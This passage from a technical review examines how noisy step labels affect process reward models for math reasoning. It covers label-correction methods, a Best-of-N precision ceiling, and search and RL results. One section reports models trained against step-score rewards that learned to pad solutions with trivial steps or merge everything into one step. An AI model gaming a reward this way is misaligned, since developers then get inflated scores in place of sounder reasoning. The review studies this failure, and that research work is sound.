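| Monte Carlo | 33.2 / 92.7 | 21.5 / 77.8 | 12.6 / 60.1 | 12.9 / 54.6 | 30.4 |
| After the judge's corrections | 55.6 / 94.5 | 41.9 / 78.5 | 22.5 / 61.2 | 20.8 / 55.7 | 44.3 |
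| After the classifier's revisions | 65.5 / 95.1 | 55.2 / 79.8 | 35.8 / 60.5 | 32.9 / 61.9 | 57.4 |

Under the same Omni-MATH assumptions as before, the false positive rate falls from 84% to 74% and then to 61%, while the false negative rate stays at 6% to 7%. A stricter threshold could not produce this pattern, because it would also reject more correct steps. These results are some of the clearest evidence that noisy labels make classifiers accept flawed steps.

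In one example from Xie and colleagues, a solution wrongly treats 481 (13 × 37) as prime. The classifier trained on Monte Carlo labels gives that step 88.9 out of 100. The score falls to 42.6 after the judge's corrections and to 35.8 after the classifier's revisions.

The split between the two stages is less certain than the total gain, because the F1 scores in the middle row do not match the accuracies beside them. Those accuracies imply an average F1 of about 47, not 44.3. If the average is 47, the judge's corrections account for about 17 points and the classifier's revisions for about 10. A smaller 1.5B classifier also improved at both stages, from 26.0 to 32.4 to 39.0.

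There is also no control that trains for the same number of rounds on unchanged labels, so some of the second gain could come from the extra training. Extra training seems unlikely to explain all of it, because Ding and colleagues found that repeated passes over synthetic labels quickly led to overfitting.

### When a classifier confirms its own bias

Xie and colleagues argue that when the classifier strongly disagrees with a label, the label is more likely to be wrong than the score, because little noise remains after the judge's corrections. This argument is hard to accept, because their own audit found that about 30% of the labels were still wrong.

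Whether revision helps depends on how often a particular kind of error gets the wrong label. The table shows the effect of one round of revision, with a threshold of 0.3, on three kinds of wrong step. It assumes that the classifier's score for each kind equals the share of those steps labelled "correct".

| Share labelled "correct" | Classifier's score | Average label after revision |
|---|---|---|
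| 10% | 0.10 | 0.01 |
| 57% | 0.57 | 0.57 |
| 90% | 0.90 | 0.99 |

In the first row, most labels are right and the revision removes nearly all the noise. In the second row, the method replaces every label with the score, but the average stays the same. In the last row, the few accurate "wrong" labels differ from the score, so the method replaces them with 0.90. This erases most of the evidence that these steps are wrong.

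Revision therefore works like a vote among similar steps. It corrects scattered mistakes but reinforces those the labelling process makes most of the time, such as marking a step correct when it contains an error that the completer nearly always fixes. The large gains on ProcessBench suggest that scattered mistakes were more common in this dataset, but the mix could differ with another completer or subject.

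The risk grows as the threshold falls. At 0.1, the method replaces a label of 1 whenever the score is below 0.9, so the classifier supplies the target for every step it is even slightly unsure about. If a round of training starts from the previous classifier, these steps have no effect at first, because the gradient depends on the difference between score and label. Checking the FPR on a small set of human labels after each round would show whether the revisions are still helping.

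### Training on final answers with a "buffer"

In *FreePRM*, Sun, Liu and colleagues (2025) start without step labels. They label every step of a solution as correct if the solution reaches the right answer and as wrong if it does not. They would label all five steps of the coat solution as wrong, even though the first two are correct.

This is equivalent to Monte Carlo labelling with one continuation, the rest of the original solution. It avoids the any-of-eight rule's bias towards "correct", but it labels many steps too low in solutions that start well and go wrong later.

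To absorb this noise, the classifier outputs three probabilities that add up to 1: right ($p^r$), wrong ($p^w$) and a buffer ($p^b$) for doubtful steps. For a step in a solution with the right answer, the loss is

$$-\log(p^r+\beta\,p^b),$$

where $\beta$ is 1 with probability $p^b$ and 0 otherwise. For a solution with the wrong answer, $p^w$ takes the place of $p^r$. If a step has the label "correct" and the classifier gives it probabilities of 0.2 for right, 0.3 for wrong and 0.5 for the buffer, ordinary cross-entropy gives a loss of 1.61. The buffer reduces the average loss to 0.98, so a doubtful label pulls less strongly on the classifier.

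The random factor $\beta$ is meant to stop the classifier from putting everything in the buffer. Sun and colleagues try to prove that training avoids this outcome, but their proof fails. If $p^b$ is 1, then $\beta$ is always 1 and the loss is 0 whatever the label. The derivative they calculate is negative, so a larger buffer reduces the expected loss. Random sampling may still help in practice, because an update with $\beta=0$ pushes the classifier to choose between right and wrong.

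The last step gets no buffer and three times the usual weight, since its label is the most reliable. Sun and colleagues tested these parts on 20% of the data.

| Random buffer factor | Extra weight on the last step | Average ProcessBench F1 |
|---|---|---|
| No | No | 28.5 |
| Yes | No | 34.3 |
| Yes | Yes | 49.1 |

Most of the gain comes from the weight on the last step, not from the buffer. The first row removes only the randomness, so the comparison does not show how a classifier with no buffer would perform. The results are also erratic. Raising the last-step weight from 3 to 5 lowers F1 from 49.1 to 35.9, and doubling the data from 20% to 40% lowers it to 41.7. Some of these differences may be due to chance variation between training runs.

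FreePRM scores 53.0 when trained on all the data. It uses the Math-Shepherd solutions and Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct, so it is closely comparable to the classifier that Zhang and colleagues trained on the same dataset's Monte Carlo labels. That classifier scores 28.9. It is surprising that labels based only on final answers could beat labels based on eight continuations, but the thresholds differ. Sun and colleagues accept a step only if $p^r$ is at least 0.9, the value that gave the best F1.

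Under the usual assumptions, the Math-Shepherd classifier has an FPR of 96% and an FNR of 0.6% on Omni-MATH, compared with 69% and 4% for FreePRM. If the scores follow the normal distributions used earlier, a stricter threshold that matched FreePRM's FNR would lower the Math-Shepherd classifier's FPR to about 84%. The threshold would then explain a little less than half of the difference in FPR.

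### Choosing solutions with mixed and reliable labels

Li and colleagues, who study problems with images, leave the labels unchanged and select which solutions to train on. Their selection rule, the Balanced-Information Score, looks for solutions that contain both correct and wrong steps and whose "correct" labels rest on many successful continuations:

$$\text{BIS}=\left[\,p(1-p)+0.05\,\right]R.$$

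Here $p$ is the share of steps labelled "correct", and $R$ is the average success rate of those steps. Suppose there are three six-step solutions. The first has four "correct" labels with an average success rate of 60%, and scores 0.163. The second has the same labels but an average success rate of 10%, and scores 0.027. The third has six "correct" labels with an average success rate of 95%, and scores 0.048. The rule ranks the first solution well above the other two. It ranks the second solution lowest because that solution's "correct" labels are likely to be overestimated.

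Li and colleagues compared several ways to choose a quarter of the data for training the same base model, InternVL2.5-8B. They tested the resulting models on VisualProcessBench, which has human labels for every step.

| Training data | Steps labelled "wrong" | F1 |
|---|---|---|
| All solutions | 3.6% | 65.1 |
| Random quarter | 3.6% | 63.4 |
| Highest $R$ | – | 62.8 |
| Lowest average success rate | 12.6% | 64.2 |
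| Mixed solutions first | 11.0% | 64.7 |
| Highest BIS | – | 65.5 |

Choosing mixed solutions accounts for 1.3 points of the 2.1-point gain over a random quarter of the data. Also selecting for reliability adds the other 0.8 points, but selecting for reliability alone does worse than random selection. This suggests that much of the method's benefit comes from reducing class imbalance. Li and colleagues tune the threshold for each classifier, so the extra wrong steps seem to have made the classifier better at recognising errors, as well as moving its decision boundary.

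The individual differences are small, and chance affects the results, since larger random subsets sometimes do worse than smaller ones. But BIS beat random selection in all twelve comparisons, at six dataset sizes for each of two base models. Its largest advantage was with Qwen2.5-VL-7B and 5% of the data, where its F1 was 64.4, compared with 53.5 for random selection. With half the data, the advantage fell to 0.5 points.

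Under this rule, a solution with no "correct" labels gets $R=1$ by definition and a score of 0.05, which is at least as high as the score of any solution whose labels are all "correct". Some solutions with no "correct" labels may come from problems the completer cannot solve, so the rule can bring in underestimated labels while it removes overestimated ones.

Changing doubtful labels worked less well than avoiding them. When Li and colleagues required two successes out of 16, instead of one, for a "correct" label, InternVL's F1 on the full data fell from 65.1 to 64.3. Requiring three lowered it to 63.0, and soft labels gave 61.5. Zhang and colleagues also found that stricter rules produced worse classifiers.

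### Learning a weight for each solution

*DreamPRM-1.5* (Cao and Xie, 2025) uses an optimiser to set how much each training solution counts. The method alternates between two tasks. It first trains the classifier on step labels, multiplying each solution's loss by its weight. It then scores a separate set of solutions, whose final answers it can check, and adjusts the weights so that the average step score better predicts whether the answer is right.

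For small datasets, the method stores a weight for each solution. For large ones, a small neural network calculates the weight from the classifier's internal representation of the solution. Limits on the weights and an initial round of ordinary training keep the process stable.

The test was to choose among eight answers from GPT-5-mini on MMMU, a set of university-level questions with images.

| Method | Accuracy |
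|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini, one answer | 80.0% |
| Most common answer | 81.4% |
| Classifier without data selection | 79.1% |
| Classifier with one weight per source dataset | 81.2% |
| Classifier with weights from a network | 83.6% |
| Classifier with a stored weight per solution | 84.6% |

The 5.5-point gain over the classifier without selection shows that the training data matters, but the weighted classifiers also learned from an extra set of checked answers, MMMU-Pro. This is a harder version of MMMU, so the weights may suit MMMU in particular. On R-Bench-V, which has a different mix of problems, accuracy rose from 27.9% with one answer to 31.3% with the network and four answers.

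These results provide little evidence about the FPR. The weights favour solutions whose labels help predict final answers, which can include solutions with overestimated labels. Because each solution has only one weight, reducing the influence of a mislabelled step also reduces the influence of the accurate labels around it.

### Why less sampling error does not mean less bias

Some noise in Monte Carlo labels comes only from the small number of continuations. In *Improving Value-based Process Verifier via Low-Cost Variance Reduction*, Sun, Li and colleagues (2026) reduce this noise without generating more text.

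One method combines the success rate measured from a step with the rate measured from the step after it. If the same model writes both the solution and the continuations, the next step is a random draw from the ways it might continue, so the average success rate over all possible next steps equals the success rate of the current step. A weighted average of the two measurements therefore has the right expected value, and with suitable weights it varies less than the current step's measurement alone. In a simulation, this reduced the variance as much as sampling about 25% more continuations would, such as ten instead of eight.

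On MATH-500, the method improved Best-of-32 accuracy by 2.2 points over the same classifier without variance reduction. Best-of-32 selection is a sensible use for the method, because the probability of success helps in choosing answers.

The researchers prove that their estimate is unbiased, but only as an estimate of the completer's success rate. If the completer repairs a wrong step 30% of the time, even a perfect measurement gives that step a label of 0.3.

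The combination can even move an individual step's label away from correctness. In the coat solution, seven of eight continuations succeed from step 2, which is correct, and one of eight from step 3, which is wrong. With weights of 0.8 and 0.2, the label for step 2 falls from 0.875 to 0.725 because of a mistake that comes after it. Across many solutions these changes average out, as the proof requires, but the labels then average to the step's success rate, not its correctness. The proof fails if a model other than the completer wrote the original solution, because the next step is then not a random draw from the completer.

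### Labels computed by a planner

A developer can avoid both completers and judges by choosing problems in which a program can check every step. Pisano and Navigli do this with planning problems, whose formal descriptions list the possible actions, what each one requires and what it changes. If a robot can lift a block only when nothing is on top of it, a program can tell whether a step that lifts the block is legal. A planner can also compute whether the goal is still reachable.

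These labels do not depend on how well a language model solves the problem, so a wrong step cannot be labeled "correct" because the model later fixed its mistake. The developer can also remove the class imbalance by generating as many wrong steps as needed.

Some ambiguity remains because a legal action that leads away from the goal may count as correct under one definition and wrong under another. Errors can also enter when a program or a language model translates between formal actions and ordinary sentences, as happened with the Lean labels discussed earlier.

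Exact labels also cover only the kinds of mistake found in the formal problems. A classifier can learn to recognise an illegal action without learning to detect a missing case in a proof. For example, Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues trained a verifier on Lean labels, and its performance on ProcessBench barely improved.

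## What happens when the classifiers select answers or train models

Agrawal and colleagues argue that false positives do more damage than false negatives, whether the classifier is used to choose among finished solutions (Best-of-N), to steer a model as it writes a solution, or as a reward in training. They say that rejecting a correct step only makes the model explore more, while accepting a wrong step leads it towards flawed reasoning. They support this with a theorem about Best-of-N and with experiments.

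### The ceiling on Best-of-N

Suppose a language model writes $N$ independent solutions to a problem, each correct with probability $p$. The classifier accepts a share $a$ of the wrong solutions (the FPR) and rejects a share $b$ of the correct ones (the FNR). The developer then returns one of the accepted solutions at random.

The classifier accepts a share $q=p(1-b)+(1-p)a$ of all solutions, so the chance that it accepts at least one of $N$ is $1-(1-q)^N$. Ignoring the cases in which it accepts none, the chance of returning a correct solution is

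$$\left[1-(1-q)^N\right]\times\frac{p(1-b)}{q}.$$

The first factor approaches 1 as $N$ grows. The second, precision, is the share of accepted solutions that are correct, and it does not depend on $N$.

With no false negatives, success therefore tends to

$$\frac{p}{p+(1-p)a}.$$

If half the solutions are correct and the FPR is 20%, the limit on the success rate is 83%, however many solutions the model writes. With no false positives, the precision is 1 and the success rate approaches 100% as the model writes more solutions. False negatives then only increase the number of samples needed. If the classifier rejects half of the correct solutions, eight samples give a 90% chance of success instead of 99.6%.

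Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, had already described this ceiling for programs resampled until one passes a set of unit tests. When they added a penalty for returning a faulty program, the best number of attempts was often below ten. They too consider false negatives less of a problem, but they say so about proof checkers, which have no false positives.

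### When the classifier makes both kinds of error

Step classifiers make both kinds of error, and the limit is then

$$\frac{p(1-b)}{p(1-b)+(1-p)a}.$$

This follows from equations in the appendix of Agrawal and colleagues' paper, although each case of their theorem sets one of the error rates to zero. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (Iyengar, 2026) derives the same limit with both error rates included. The odds that the returned solution is correct are $p/(1-p)$ multiplied by $(1-b)/a$. Accepting half as many correct solutions therefore lowers the odds as much as accepting twice as many wrong ones, and no amount of sampling can offset either change.

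The PRMBench results for Qwen's released 7B classifier and for PRISM, the version Agrawal and colleagues retrained on pairs of steps, can illustrate the size of the effect. The figures below are not predictions, because the PRMBench results are error rates on steps and the theorem concerns whole solutions.

| Share of solutions that are correct | Released classifier (FPR 69.3%, FNR 4.3%) | PRISM (FPR 47.1%, FNR 12.7%) | PRISM's FPR with the released FNR |
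|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 13% | 17% | 18% |
| 50% | 58% | 65% | 67% |
| 90% | 93% | 94% | 95% |

When half the solutions are correct, PRISM raises the ceiling from 58% to 65%. It would have reached 67% without the extra false negatives.

The odds are more sensitive to the FPR than to the FNR, but how much more depends on the classifier. A small change in the FPR moves the odds $(1-b)/a$ times as much as an equal change in the FNR. This ratio is 19 for a classifier with error rates of 5%, but only 1.4 for the released classifier, because its FPR is so high. The case for ignoring false negatives is therefore weakest for the classifiers that accept most wrong steps.

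The ceiling is also lowest on hard problems, where few solutions are correct. *Mining or Synthesis?* (2026) proves that an accepted solution is more likely to be a false positive if the model took more attempts to produce it. Human experts who rechecked accepted solutions found the same trend.

### From steps to solutions, and from verdicts to scores

A developer could apply the theorem to whole solutions by accepting only those in which the classifier accepts every step. Suppose every solution has ten steps, each flawed solution has one wrong step, and the classifier's mistakes are independent. The released classifier then accepts 64% of flawless solutions and 47% of flawed ones, while PRISM accepts 26% and 14%. The ceilings are still 58% and 65%, because the nine correct steps in a flawed solution reduce its chance of acceptance by the same factor as nine steps in a flawless one.

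But PRISM now needs more samples to reach its ceiling. With eight samples, it rejects all of them 17% of the time. If the developer picks one at random in those cases, overall success is 62%, against 58% for the released classifier. Both classifiers would do better if flawed solutions contained more than one wrong step. With two, the ceilings rise to 66% and 77%.

The larger gap between the theorem and practice is that classifiers output scores, which best-of-N compares without using a threshold. Iyengar shows that, as N grows, the success rate then approaches the precision among the highest-scoring solutions. If 10% of correct solutions and 1% of wrong ones share the highest score, and half of all solutions are correct, the limit is 91%. The classifier could reach this limit even if it accepted 69% of wrong solutions at a threshold of 0.5. Another classifier with the same false positive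 rate could have a much lower limit if it gave its highest scores to polished but wrong solutions.

In *ROC-N-Reroll*, Dorner and colleagues (2026) prove that accuracy on a problem depends on the shape of the ROC curve, which plots the share of correct solutions accepted against the share of incorrect solutions accepted at every threshold. They also show that one generally cannot predict results with many samples from results with few.

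This weakens the link between PRISM's lower FPR and better selection. Earlier estimates suggested that a stricter threshold on the released classifier would produce much of the same reduction. If PRISM only shifted the logits by a constant, the same solution would still have the highest minimum score, as with oversampling.

### PRISM in search

Agrawal and colleagues compared the two classifiers on 100 problems from MATH-500, the AIME 2024 competition and LiveCodeBench, a set of programming problems. They tested Best-of-N and guided beam search, in which the model writes several partial solutions and the classifier's scores help determine which to continue.

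PRISM did better in all reported settings. The largest reported gains were 22% for guided search and 33% for Best-of-N, but the paper doesn't specify whether these are percentage points or relative increases. The Best-of-N gains on MATH-500 were especially large when a Llama model wrote the solutions instead of a Qwen model.

The test sets are small. At 50% accuracy, the standard error on 100 problems is 5 points. AIME 2024 has only 30 problems, so each one counts for 3.3 points. Agrawal and colleagues show error bars only for Best-of-N on MATH-500. *V-STaR* (2024) warns that Best-of-N estimates can vary a lot between draws, and recommends averaging over many subsets of a larger pool of solutions. The results consistently favor PRISM across several tests and generators, which is some evidence that it helps, but the size of the gain is uncertain.

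The experiments also don't test the theorem, because they choose answers by a weighted vote. The developer adds up the scores of all solutions that reach the same final answer and returns the answer with the highest total. As $N$ grows, this vote settles on one answer for each problem, right or wrong, so the ceiling doesn't apply.

With yes-or-no scores, the right answer wins if the most common wrong answer is less than $(1-b)/a$ times as common as the right one. That ratio is 1.4 for the released classifier's PRMBench rates and 1.9 for PRISM's. If 30% of solutions reach the right answer and 50% share the same wrong one, the right answer loses at the first ratio and wins at the second. This assumes that the classifier is equally likely to accept every wrong answer. Iyengar found that a third of wrong MATH-500 answers fooled at least six of eight language-model judges, so a common wrong answer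 may also be unusually convincing.

The vote can benefit from lower scores even if the ranking stays the same. Two solutions with scores of 0.95 and 0.80 have nearly equal votes. Lowering both logits by 2 turns the scores into 0.72 and 0.35, so the first solution counts about twice as much as the second. Applying such a shift to the released classifier as a control would show how much of PRISM's gain comes from recognising errors better.

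### Correct paths that search discards

Beam search does not return to a partial solution once it has dropped it, so wrongly rejecting a step can lose a correct solution. Yu, Li and Wang (2025), in *Scaling Flaws of Verifier-Guided Search in Mathematical Reasoning*, measured this effect by comparing beam search with sampling complete solutions. They trained step classifiers on Math-Shepherd's Monte Carlo labels and recorded how often at least one finished solution was correct.

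With one finished solution on GSM8K, guided search was more than 20 points ahead. By 16 solutions it had fallen behind, and at 32 it was about 5 points behind on GSM8K and nearly 30 points behind on MATH. The gap was generally larger on harder problems, which search is supposed to help with.

Yu and colleagues then looked for the cause in searches guided by a value model instead of a step classifier. In 77% to 89% of the failed searches, the model had written a partial solution that could still succeed, but at some step the search dropped all such solutions. A search can drop a good path because its score is too low (a false negative) or because bad paths score too high (false positives). Still, the finding contradicts the idea that false negatives only make a search take longer.

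Despite these results, complete sampling may not give better final answers, because a developer still has to select the right solution from the 32 and will sometimes select a wrong one.

Mistakes also build up over a long search. *Taming Imperfect Process Verifiers* shows that errors that seem harmless in a single score can ruin standard step-by-step decoding.

Zhang and colleagues tried a simpler search, in which the classifier picks the best of eight candidates for each step. Average accuracy over seven test sets was 63.5% with Qwen's released 7B classifier and 62.2% with Skywork-PRM-7B, a difference of only 1.3 points, although Qwen's classifier scored 31 points higher in F1 on ProcessBench. Taking the most common answer among eight complete solutions gave 62.5%.

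Zhang and colleagues note that the highest-scoring step may be wrong, and that even a correct step may not lead to the answer. They suggest that a value model may be better suited to search. Training on Monte Carlo labels may therefore be less of a problem for search than for detecting errors.

### PRISM as a reward

In reinforcement learning, the classifier's scores change the model itself. Agrawal and colleagues start from a standard objective that rewards high scores but penalises moving too far from the original model. Under the best policy for this objective, the odds of writing a correct next step instead of a wrong one are the original odds multiplied by

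$$\exp\left(\frac{r^+-r^-}{\beta}\right),$$

where $r^+$ and $r^-$ are the two scores and $\beta$ is the strength of the penalty.

With $\beta=0.1$ and scores of 0.85 for the correct step and 0.80 for the wrong one, training multiplies the odds in favour of the correct step by 1.65. If the classifier either overrates the wrong step or underrates the correct step by 0.10, the factor falls to 0.61. Under this formula, the two kinds of error have the same effect on the odds between two such steps.

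Agrawal and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-1.5B using GRPO, with each classifier as the reward. GRPO samples a group of solutions for each problem and reinforces those that score above the group's average. The last column converts their percentages into numbers of problems, based on the usual test set sizes.

| Test set | Released classifier | PRISM | Change in problems solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 31.2% | 42.5% | +150 of 1,319 |
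| AMC | 3.6% | 9.6% | +5 of 83 |
| MATH-500 | 14.2% | 15.8% | +8 of 500 |
| Minerva | 6.3% | 5.9% | −1 of 272 |
| Olympiad | 5.0% | 4.0% | −7 of 675 |
| AIME | 0% | 0% | 0 |

Only the GSM8K gain is clearly larger than the test's sampling error. The AMC result amounts to five problems, though it looks large as a percentage.

Even the GSM8K result compares only one training run per classifier, and two runs with the same classifier might also differ. Agrawal and colleagues do not report the model's accuracy before training, so PRISM may have raised it more than the other classifier did, or both may have lowered it and PRISM lowered it less.

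Training a model against a classifier can also expose weaknesses in the classifier that a fixed test set doesn't reveal. *ScalePRM* (2025) reports that models trained on rewards from generative PRMs learned to add steps. When part of the reward was the average step score, both the reward and the number of steps kept rising. For example, a solution with nine correct steps and one wrong one has a step average of 90%, and adding ten trivial correct steps would raise it to 95%.

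Conversely, in *Stop Summation* (2025), one way of calculating the reward penalised solutions with more steps, and the model learned to put its whole solution in one very long step. These failures come from how developers combine step scores, so cleaner or better-balanced labels would not necessarily prevent them.

### Why Best-of-8 and ProcessBench disagree

Zhang and colleagues tested their classifiers on both Best-of-8 and ProcessBench. For Best-of-8, Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct wrote eight solutions to each problem in seven test sets, and the classifier selected the one with the highest product of step scores. The first three classifiers in the table rank in opposite orders on the two tests. The last row is an outcome reward model, which is trained to score whole solutions.

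| Model | Best-of-8 accuracy | ProcessBench F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Monte Carlo labels | 65.9% | 40.1 |
| Judge labels | 65.3% | 46.5 |
| Human labels (PRM800K) | 64.9% | 56.5 |
| Monte Carlo labels (Math-Shepherd) | 64.3% | 28.9 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B (released) | 67.6% | 73.5 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B (released) | 69.3% | 78.3 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-RM-72B (outcome reward model) | 68.9% | 38.9 |

Zhang and colleagues attribute the reversal to the many solutions that reach right answers through flawed steps, which best-of-8 counts as successes. Suppose two of eight solutions reach the right answer, both with a flawed step, and another reaches a wrong answer only because of a small slip near the end. A classifier that overlooks flawed steps, as training on Monte Carlo labels encourages, can choose one of the two right answers and succeed. One that penalises those steps heavily may instead choose the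 solution with the slip and fail.

The explanation is plausible, but the reversal is small. The classifier trained on Monte Carlo labels leads the one trained on human labels by one point, and about 70% of that gap comes from Minerva, where it solved 13 more of 272 problems. Over the other six test sets, the average gap is under 0.4 points. None of the first four classifiers beat a plain majority vote, which scored 66.2%.

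The method of combining step scores matters as much as the labels. Multiplying the scores puts the classifier trained on human labels 0.6 points ahead of the one trained on Math-Shepherd's Monte Carlo labels, while using only the last step's score puts it 0.7 points behind. The last score suits Monte Carlo labels because it estimates the chance of success after the whole solution. The lowest score suits human labels better.

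Some classifiers seem to judge mainly the final answer. Four released PRMs, including Math-Shepherd-PRM-7B and Skywork-PRM-7B, gave their lowest score to the last step in more than 40% of solutions. Zhang and colleagues attribute this to developers optimising for Best-of-N. Qwen's released classifiers did this much less often and do well on both tests, so a classifier can select answers well without accepting flawed steps.

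The outcome reward model chooses answers almost as well as the 72B step classifier but scores only half as high on ProcessBench. A model can do well on Best-of-N by picking out solutions with right answers by any means, whereas ProcessBench requires it to find the first error. PRMBench measures the FPR directly but gives little information about how the scores rank competing solutions.

Guided search also depends on whether the classifier can tell which partial solutions can still succeed, and reinforcement learning on whether its scores stay reliable when a model is trained to raise them. In mathematics, PRISM measures both uses only by final answers. These results can show that a classifier helps a model get more answers right, but not that the reasoning is sounder. Testing that would require people to check the steps in the solutions each classifier selects or each trained model writes,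 which Agrawal and colleagues did not do.
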